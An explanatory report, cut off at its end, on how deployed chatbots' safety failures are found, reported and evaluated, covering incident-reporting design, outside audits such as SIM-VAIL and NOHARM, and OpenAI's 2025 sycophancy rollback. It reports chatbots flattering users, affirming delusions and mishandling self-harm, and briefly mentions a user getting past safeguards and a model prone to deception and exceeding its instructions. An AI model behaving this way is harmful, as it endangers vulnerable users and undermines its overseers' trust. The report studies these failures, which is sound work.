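# Evaluating and reporting the safety failures of deployed chatbots

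## What counts as a chatbot safety failure, and the path from finding to fix

A chatbot safety failure is a reply, or a long run of replies, from a conversational AI product that harms someone or could. Chatbots in public use have encouraged self-harm, agreed with delusions and given dangerous advice. Many people now bring personal troubles to them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 24% of US adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16% for companionship. Companies, regulators and researchers are still working out how reports of a failure should get from the person who notices it to the people who can fix it. They have borrowed much of their thinking from aviation, medicine and other industries with a longer record of accidents.

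In an invented case, a first-year physics student named Hanna uses a homework chatbot. A small tutoring company (the operator) offers the app and pays a large AI company (the developer) for access to the underlying model. For two weeks Hanna asks about pendulums and problem sets. In the third week she mentions a pattern she has noticed in the constants at the back of her textbook, and the chatbot calls the idea striking. She returns to it on each of the next two nights. By week six the chats run to several thousand messages and she has stopped going to lectures. She believes she has found a law of nature that her professors are hiding, and the chatbot's replies affirm that belief.

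Hanna can see every message, but she does not think anything is wrong. Her brother knows she isn't sleeping and has read perhaps four screenshots. The tutoring company stores the chats, but nobody there reads them. The developer may hold a copy, depending on the contract, but its automated filters may well not flag a conversation about physics. If anyone reports the problem, it will probably be the brother, and he will write to the tutoring company because its name is on the app. That company can rewrite its instructions to the model or cap the length of a chat, but only the developer can retrain the model.

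Real cases look much like this one. Moore and colleagues gathered 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. That figure is rough because a language model labelled the messages, and it matched the majority human label about 78% of the time. We also can't tell how common such episodes are from 19 volunteers, many of them from a support group.

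### Flaws, near misses and incidents

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a condition in a system that enables it to cause harm. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system operates somewhere the harm could happen. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that caused harm. Hazards and situations are both conditions, now commonly called "flaws", while near misses and harm events both count as incidents.

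In Hanna's case, the flaw is the model's tendency to go along with grand claims as a chat gets longer. It existed before she opened the app, and a tester could have found it. If she decides to leave university but her brother talks her out of it the night before, the incident is a near miss. It becomes a harm event if she goes into hospital. The line between a near miss and a harm event is blurry for psychological harm, because six weeks of lost sleep is arguably harm already.

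*Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits "AI incident" to events that lead to actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly do so. Hanna's near miss is therefore an incident for Wei and Heim but a hazard for the OECD. Laws define even narrower classes, such as "serious incident". Wei and Heim's broader definition is better for learning from failures, because near misses make up most of the evidence. In a hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

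A safety failure also differs from a security breach. Safety measures protect people from the system, while security measures protect the system from outsiders. Engineers can often patch a security hole, but a safety failure is probabilistic and can seldom be eliminated completely. The two categories do overlap. One user in the chat-log study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted that message into conversation after conversation. This looks like a security problem, because the user got around a control, and also a safety problem, because the product helped an unwell person do it.

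Ordinary complaints, such as those about billing or a wrong calculus answer, belong in a separate queue, and Wei and Heim warn that they can swamp a reporting system. They should still be kept, because some may describe safety failures. A message to the tutoring company that "the bot flatters my sister too much", for example, would arrive as a complaint. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, points out that many companies already collect "incident analogues" such as user complaints and bug reports, which he considers underdeveloped in policy (McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*).

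### Why these failures are hard to report

Chatbots do not give the same answer every time. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 30 suicide-related questions, 100 times each through the public app and another 100 times each through the application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build products on a model. In one question, someone who felt out of options asked whether suicide might be justified. Google's Gemini answered directly in 52 of 100 tries in its app and refused or deflected in the rest. Anthropic's Claude answered directly 3 times in 100 in its app and 77 times in 100 through the API. The researchers acknowledge that a direct answer is not always harmful, but this variation matters to anyone trying to confirm a report.

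Suppose a user reports a reply that turns up 3 times in 100, and a staff member tries the same question ten times. If the tries are independent, the chance of never seeing the reply is 0.97^10, or about 74%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires roughly a hundred tries. Hanna's brother has another problem, because her app runs on the API. On the questions that clinicians had rated riskiest, Cantor and colleagues got direct answers 24.8% of the time through APIs and 4.6% through public apps. A developer that checked only its own app could honestly report finding nothing. Companies also update their apps often and without notice, so the version that produced the reply may be gone.

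It is less clear how much this instability affects responses to self-harm requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through four small open models, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, the response to between 18% and 28% of the requests changed at least once among refusal, partial help and compliance. Responses varied most for copyright requests and least for the 15 self-harm requests. Perhaps models recognise a blunt request more reliably than the ambiguous questions that Cantor and colleagues used.

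Harm can also build up over many turns, even when no single message would count as a failure. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave a range of older and newer models conversation histories from 18 users who had experienced delusions, then scored the next reply. When they included 350 more earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-4o and 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, which is older still. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 claimed a personal bond with the user more often than its smaller Haiku 4.5 did. The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone badly, so the rates do not describe everyday use. They also scored one reply at a time, so they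 could not measure how the whole conversation would have gone with a newer model.

Most studies covered by *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 clinical review, sent a chatbot one scripted prompt and graded one answer. This method misses harm that develops over several exchanges, as does a reporting form with a single box for "the harmful response".

Chats are private and the company holds the logs, so the chat-log researchers collected theirs through a volunteer survey from September 2025 to January 2026 and by working with a support organisation, the Human Line Project. They want companies to share anonymised adverse event data with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Adverse event reports, which medicine has used for decades, record that harm followed the use of a product without implying that the product caused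 it.

That caution about cause is useful because cause is often disputed. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that a full reading of his chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. The company said that the family had quoted selected excerpts, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, the technology site The Decoder reported, so outsiders cannot check either account. Prior illness complicates other cases too. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar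 disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had.

A failure may not have a single cause. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), an analysis of 19 users' transcripts, gives quantitative evidence that false beliefs grow as user and chatbot amplify each other. An investigator can still ask whether a different reply would have slowed that growth, since developers can change how the chatbot replies.

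Report counts alone also do not show whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that a raw count depends on how readily people report, how many people use the product, and how often use leads to harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Their estimate of the harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The twelve entries included six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite stories, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

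### From detection to correction

Before a finding does any good, someone must detect the failure, report it, triage it, investigate it, correct it and tell others. Hanna's brother detects the failure and reports it to the tutoring company. Triage means sorting reports by severity and credibility and assigning each one to a named person. Here a support agent would have to recognise that a message about flattery may concern a psychiatric emergency, and pass it to the developer. An investigator at the developer then needs the full log, the model version that was running and the tutoring company's instructions to the model, and has to replay the conversation many times.

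A corrective action needs an owner, a deadline and a check that it worked, not just a changed prompt. For this flaw, the check would have to use long conversations. The last step is to tell the brother, the other companies that build on the same model, rival developers whose models may share the flaw, and in some cases a regulator. The process can fail at any step. According to Wei and Heim, the later steps are the weakest in AI because the field has yet to agree on how to classify incidents, investigate them or evaluate a remedy.

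### Learning and accountability

People report failures to learn how to prevent them from happening again and to hold those responsible accountable for harm. Accountability works through penalties or compulsory changes, and it also aims to deter carelessness in others. A single channel could in principle serve both purposes, but Wei and Heim found that few do, because the two call for opposite designs. An engineer who knows that a frank report may lead to a fine will write a vague one or none. In a survey of healthcare providers that they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents.

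AI companies have the same worry. McGregor observes that engineers need a detailed, honest account of how a chatbot hurt someone, but that the same account is what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find. He advises in-house lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That might well produce better chatbots, but it would do little for Hanna's family if they wanted to know what the company had known, and when.

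Fear of penalties may sometimes improve safety. Kesari's 2023 analysis, which Wei and Heim cite, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful. The usual solution is to separate reporting from enforcement. In US aviation, regulators can impose penalties, but NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the body that licenses them.

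### Seven design choices

To find out what else the designers of a reporting system must decide, Wei and Heim started with 22 safety-critical industries and kept nine: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They kept industries whose reporting systems were public and well documented, took reports from at least two kinds of party and did not exist mainly for emergency response. They drew seven dimensions from the literature on those industries, each covering a choice that the designers of any reporting system must make. Because they picked industries with established reporting, mostly in the United States, the comparison shows how such systems differ but cannot show whether having one makes an industry safer.

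| Dimension | Options | Hanna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Her brother wants the chatbot fixed; after a hospital stay he may also want someone to answer for it |
| Who reports to whom | Users, third parties, employees, companies or governments, reporting to a company, a database or an agency | Brother to tutoring company, then tutoring company to developer |
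| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Near miss or harm event, depending on how one counts six bad weeks |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for the brother; a law may bind the companies if the harm is grave enough |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that an investigator can find the right log |
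| What follows | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | An internal investigation, then a warning to other operators |

Anonymity protects people who fear reprisal, but Wei and Heim note that it can make follow-up impossible. This problem is especially serious with chatbots, because without an account name or a conversation identifier, the developer cannot find the six weeks of messages that explain the four screenshots. The choice of recipient matters as much. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If chatbot users behave the same way, most reports will go to operators, and a small tutoring company may have no procedure for forwarding them.

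Proposals for AI incident reporting often leave out parts of how the reporting would work. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles against the seven dimensions of their framework, and only three covered them all. Twenty-one did not address whether reporters would be anonymous, 18 whether reporting would be compulsory, and 14 what would happen after a report came in.

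## Who tests chatbots, and whom they answer to

Hanna's brother found the failure in her homework chatbot by accident. Many of the tests that evaluators run to find such failures would miss this one because it took weeks of chat to develop. Who pays for a test and who grants access to the chatbot largely determine what an evaluator can see and whether the public ever reads the result.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Usual access | Who receives the findings | Who may stop publication |
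|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | The developer or operator | Unreleased models, internal settings, chat logs | Managers and product teams | The company |
| Paid outside testers, including red-teamers | The developer, in fees or free use of its models | Early models through a special interface, sometimes with safeguards removed | The developer, then readers of any published summary | The developer, where the contract requires its approval |
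| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Unreleased models and details of safeguards, by voluntary agreement | The developer, other government bodies and sometimes the public | The institute, within the terms it agreed with the developer |
| Academics | Universities, public grants and foundations, sometimes companies | The public app or the API, plus any logs that users donate | Other researchers and the public | Usually nobody, unless a funding or access agreement says otherwise |
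| Consumer and child-safety groups | Mostly donors and members | The public app, often through test accounts | Parents, journalists and lawmakers | Nobody outside the group |

Company staff see more than any other testers. Within the limits of privacy law and their contracts, they can read chat logs. They can also look up which model and which system prompt (the standing instructions for every conversation) a user had on a given day, and ask a colleague to fix a flaw the same afternoon. But they are evaluating their own company's product. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that the company runs the evaluation, picks the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes the result without needing anyone to confirm it.

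Developers also hire outsiders. OpenAI describes its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers all outside assessors money or free use of its models, which some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. In return, they may get early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written-out reasoning. One contract excerpt allows non-commercial publication only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Another, apparently from a different agreement, exempts research results obtained from a version that the public can already use.

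The non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on the evaluation. METR (2026) describes an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and says it changed none of its conclusions after their review. OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

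Government institutes get comparable access without working for the developer. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government give feedback through a taskforce of national-security experts.

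Britain's AI Security Institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it planned to test models before and after deployment and to share information with companies, policymakers and the public. It has since reported that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to a UK government factsheet, developers use the institute's findings to strengthen those safeguards.

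Little of this privileged access seems to go into testing for what happened to Hanna. OpenAI lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model pursuing hidden aims) as subjects for its independent evaluations, and CAISI's agreements focus on national security. OpenAI consults clinicians about mental health through a physician network and an expert council. But academics and campaigners do much of the published testing of how chatbots treat distressed people, mostly through the same app or API as any other customer.

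Academics can usually publish without asking the developer, and some receive public money. Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* describes a project, funded by the AI Security Institute, on the design of AI companion apps. Consumer and child-safety groups, such as the American non-profit Common Sense Media, come closest to seeing what an ordinary customer sees, because they try the apps through test accounts. They then publish warnings for parents. None of these outsiders can look at other people's chats. They may also break a product's terms of use by trying to make it fail, so they have a strong interest in legal protection.

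### SIM-VAIL, an outside audit

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested how chatbots respond to people with mental illness. Their method, SIM-VAIL, uses three language models for each conversation. One plays the user, another is the chatbot under test, and a third scores the chatbot's replies.

Each simulated user has one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six aims for the chat, which makes 30 profiles. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a persistent fear of abandonment. The aims are to have a belief confirmed, get reassurance, depend on the chatbot emotionally, play down symptoms, get permission or help for something risky, and glorify distress or an extreme mental state. The researchers ran each profile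 three times against each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations. If a doctor found that Hanna was manic, her closest match would be the profile that pairs mania with wanting a belief confirmed.

Three psychiatrists wrote the profiles. They told the simulated users to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure without asking directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended when the model playing the user judged that a safety failure had occurred, or after ten turns of one message and one reply each. Half the conversations lasted eight turns or more.

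The judge model then scored each conversation and each individual turn from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental-health risk. The main results use one of these dimensions, an overall rating of "concerning behavior". Others included specific failings such as mishandling self-harm, playing along with delusions, encouraging dependence and giving inappropriate medical advice.

Scores from a language model are of little use unless clinicians broadly agree with them. Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors, who gave 488 ratings to 375 single exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied or what score the judge model had given. The doctors' ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the model's, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. That is modest, but the ratings of two doctors who judged the same exchange had a correlation of only 0.41. The judge model seems about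 as reliable as one more doctor, though doctors often disagree with each other on these ratings.

None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. The doctors also saw only one message and one reply at a time, so they could not confirm the scores for whole conversations. To check those scores, the study relied on one of its own lead authors, a psychiatrist, who rated a third of the 810 conversations and agreed fairly closely with the judge model (0.73 on a related measure).

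Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had OCD. They scored lower for concerning behaviour with healthy simulated users who had the same six aims. Problems tended to arise when a habit that helps in most chats reinforced a particular illness. For example, warm agreement may comfort someone after a bad day, but it can convince someone in a manic episode that a reckless plan is brilliant. The researchers call this a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", which gave the method the second half of its name.

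Risk also rose over successive turns, most steeply in conversations about mania and psychosis. The conversations followed four patterns: some stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually, some went wrong soon after the first turn and stayed bad, and some worsened and then recovered. In roughly 500 conversations, the researchers replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more on the ten-point scale with a calmer one, then continued the conversation. Later replies scored lower for at least five turns, but only by about 0.4 points. Filtering out a single bad reply would therefore help a little, and a filter would probably need to keep catching them. The method may also account for some of the rise in risk, because the model playing the user kept trying to provoke a failure, which few real users do on purpose.

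Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came next at 3.02. The exception was xAI, whose newer Grok 4 scored worst of the nine models tested. Developers have since released newer models (OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 by the time of METR's test), so the ranking is a record of older models and is less useful for choosing a current one.

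Claude's lead needs checking because Anthropic's models also played the user and scored the conversations. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9, and the researchers concluded that the choice of judge did not explain Claude's first place. But GPT-5's own score of 3.02 came from the Anthropic judge, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. The researchers also found that models score their own replies more leniently than other models do. But when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rescored all the conversations, it largely agreed with the main judge (correlation 0.91). Claude's first place looks sound, though the size of its lead is less certain.

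The study spans more than one row of the table. Two of its six authors work at the AI Security Institute, and a third, who supervised the project, works at Microsoft AI and owns Microsoft stock. The institute funded the simulations through a grant but did not run them. Microsoft paid for the doctors' ratings and treated that work as ordinary product development. The researchers tested nine chatbots from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but did not test Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. They disclose the affiliations and funding and are releasing the code and conversations so that others can check the work.

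### NOHARM, a test of medical advice

Medical advice is easier to grade than a conversation with someone in distress, because specialists can often agree on what a good answer contains. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with 100 real questions that doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford. They altered details to protect the patients and wrote ten variants of each case, changing only details that should not affect the answer. Across the cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, and three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action for benefit and harm. A chatbot could fail by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something important. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe.

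One question concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted dangerously to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue the drug. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

In mid-2026 the main comparison covered 20 general and specialist models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools did best as a group. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Even the weakest system was better than taking no action, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

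These percentages do not measure how often patients are harmed. The questions came from doctors, who describe a case far better than most patients could. An automatic grader also counted a step as missing if the reply only implied it, although the grader generally agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of how doctors use the advice. They gave 101 physicians six cases each, some with access to GPT-5.4 and some with only conventional references. The physicians wrote better plans when they had the model, but they often left out good suggestions it had made, and they scored below the best models working alone. Tests of a model's replies may therefore overstate how much its advice helps in practice.

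University, government and foundation grants paid for much of this work. Three authors disclose consulting for Google or Google DeepMind, whose models were in the test. The researchers keep 70% of the cases private, so developers cannot simply train their models on the answers.

### What simulated users can show

Simulations are good for comparing chatbots and for finding out what triggers a failure. A simulated user can bring the same history and aim to every chatbot, and a researcher can go back, change one message and see what follows. Simulations also allow tests that would be unethical with a real person, such as having someone in a manic episode talk to nine chatbots to see which one makes things worse.

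Tests with simulated users are much weaker evidence about how many real users come to harm. *SimAI* (2026), which put 42 simulated users through prolonged conversations with three models, cautions that its safety estimates depend on how clinically valid the simulator is and how much of people's behaviour it covers. Weilnhammer and colleagues call SIM-VAIL's results a "risk floor", but its simulated users were trying to cause failures, so the results could overstate how often ordinary users meet them.

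The doctors in that study rated 80% of the exchanges they saw as at least broadly plausible. *VERA-MH* (2026), another test of chatbots with simulated users, gives good reasons not to rely on such ratings. Clinicians may know best how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually more direct with chatbots, and it is unclear what a realistic chat should look like. A model told to play a certain kind of person may also produce a stereotype. The obvious check would be to compare simulated chats with real logs, such as those Moore and colleagues collected.

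The length of simulated conversations may be a bigger problem. SIM-VAIL stops at ten turns. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote scenarios for simulated teenagers whose conversations lasted up to 20 exchanges. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) also uses 20, because most conversations in its pilot tests had converged by about turn 15. They may have converged only because the model playing the user stopped producing anything new. Hanna exchanged several thousand messages with her chatbot over six weeks, and *DelusionEval* found that some failures became more common when models were given hundreds more earlier messages from real users.

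### Testing a model and testing a product

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models behind all nine chatbots through APIs, without the system prompts, safety filters and memory of past chats that the public apps may add. API tests may overstate or understate the danger of the public products, so testing one can't safely replace testing the other. Cantor and colleagues got far more direct answers to high-risk suicide questions through APIs than through apps. For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues entered the 100 basic cases by hand into several clinical AI products. The products scored below the API results wherever both were available, although the two sets of tests took place weeks apart.

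If an evaluator finds a flaw before release, the developer can retrain the model or hold it back before anyone gets hurt. The evaluator may also get a version without safeguards, which helps show whether safe behaviour comes from the model or from filters around it. But no test before release can cover later changes to the product. Operators add their own instructions, as Hanna's tutoring company did, and developers change models and system prompts without notice. One company told Wu and colleagues that it was updating its system and asked them to repeat the test, so they did and published both results.

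An audit of a live product describes it as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports specify the model, its settings, its tools and its safeguards. This is sensible, but someone testing a public app often cannot do it, because only the company knows exactly what was running. The tester can still record the date, save the full conversations and test again a few weeks later.

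### Independence against access

Only an insider with the logs can estimate how often a failure happens among real users, find the version that produced it and check whether a fix worked. Hanna's brother, who has four screenshots, would need that kind of help. But an insider who finds something serious has to persuade the company first to fix it and then to tell anyone else.

Outsiders can compare rival products and name the worst one, which a company is unlikely to do when the product is its own. But companies can take away their access. Belli recalls that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising, and that in 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics. Chatbots are even harder to study because outsiders have to ask users to donate their chats, which is slow and tends to attract people with a particular story to tell.

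Who decides what to test also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm companies' safety claims, test them by independent methods and add expertise. These are useful aims, but such assessments may miss harms the company has made no claim about, and an overlong chat about physics could easily be one.

Some arrangements try to combine independence with access. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platforms' public and private data to study systemic risks. Belli, who worked on the access rules, contrasts this with the voluntary access that chatbot companies can still change or withdraw. A similar right to chatbot data would need stricter privacy protection, because people tell chatbots things they would never post, and every extra person with access to the logs could leak them.

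Changing how assessors are funded is easier than giving them more access. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no assessor depended on a single client. Because the Frontier Model Forum would help start the fund with money from its founding members, the companies being tested would still need to be kept out of choosing the assessors. The fund alone would not give assessors access to logs. Similarly, a public grant from the AI Security Institute paid for SIM-VAIL's simulations, but the researchers still had to use public APIs.

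A legal right of access would help most in cases like Hanna's, because the evidence is in the logs. Until one exists, developers could at least write METR's informal understanding into their contracts, which would let developers remove confidential details from a report but not block its conclusions. US state attorneys general have already demanded outside audits, and such a clause would let the auditors publish what they found.

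## How specialists review failures, and whether they can stop a release

A company's specialists can spot a failure before any customer encounters it, but someone else usually decides whether to release the model. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, felt wrong to some of OpenAI's testers. The company released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of honesty or their own good. OpenAI published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

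### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates a released model by training it further. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. One signal may reward correct answers and another safe ones. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, so the new signal favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

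Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users a new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs on prepared prompts before a launch, also looked good.

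The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers had named the problem, and OpenAI can't explain the launch by saying the warning was vague.

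OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The case for waiting therefore rested on the testers' judgement, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once about absurd flattery. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it started the rollback, which took about 24 hours. But the late-March version it restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the same of "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to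 go back further because it would lose gains in maths, science and coding.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because Hanna went back to her homework chatbot night after night, and those visits would have counted as evidence that she was satisfied.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do so based on qualitative warnings, even when A/B results looked good. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, contain the best public evidence of whether it has kept that promise.

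GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before OpenAI had its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. When OpenAI later ran them, the August version gave acceptable answers in 27.3% of the mental-health cases and 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). An October update scored 92.6% and 97.6%. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes the August scores look worse than everyday performance and probably makes the October scores look too good.

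The next releases tested the promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on both new tests, but OpenAI released it in November 2025. Early A/B test data had pointed to a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but there were too few cases to be confident about either.

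OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm, both in prepared conversations and in longer ones with a simulated user. OpenAI released it in March 2026 after an online experiment showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. This resembles its reasoning in April 2025, when it gave reassuring results from real users more weight than a warning from another source. But the online data were better this time because OpenAI measured undesirable replies, not just whether people liked the replies.

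If a model is released despite a drop in its safety score, the lower score can also become the baseline for the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls the May 2026 model comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant on self-harm, and their scores on the prepared conversations were close, at 87.8% and 88.4%. But GPT-5.2 Instant had scored 93.6%. OpenAI tested for significant changes only against the previous production model, so readers have to compare the scores in the table themselves to see that the new model hadn't recovered from the earlier drop. The new model did significantly worse on gore and sexual content, which OpenAI addressed partly with filters outside the model.

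In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. These failings matter most when a model acts as an agent, and they are quite different from flattering a student about her physics.

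The promise has had some effect. OpenAI now tests for behaviour it once left to vibe checks, and bad results can block a launch, though published declines on mental health and self-harm have not yet done so. Those launches are hard to call breaches, because OpenAI never said how large a decline would be too large and may have dropped other candidates without telling anyone. Outsiders can't judge the size of the declines well either. Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* that OpenAI gives almost no detail about its internal benchmark beyond the category names.

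Commercial pressure continues. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### How OpenAI brought in clinicians

The testers who doubted the April update specialised in how a model should behave, not in mental illness. OpenAI has since relied more on its Global Physician Network, nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 of them contributed to the October update of GPT-5. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult prompts, while others rated replies or gave general advice.

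Much of this work feeds into what OpenAI calls taxonomies, which are written guides to the signs of a sensitive conversation and to what good and bad replies look like. One covers psychosis and mania, as well as milder signs such as isolated delusions. Another separates healthy use of a chatbot from an attachment that interferes with the user's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Outside experts review the definitions, and OpenAI then uses the guides to train and score the model.

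OpenAI announced that the update had cut undesired replies by 65% to 80%. Its post contains three different comparisons:

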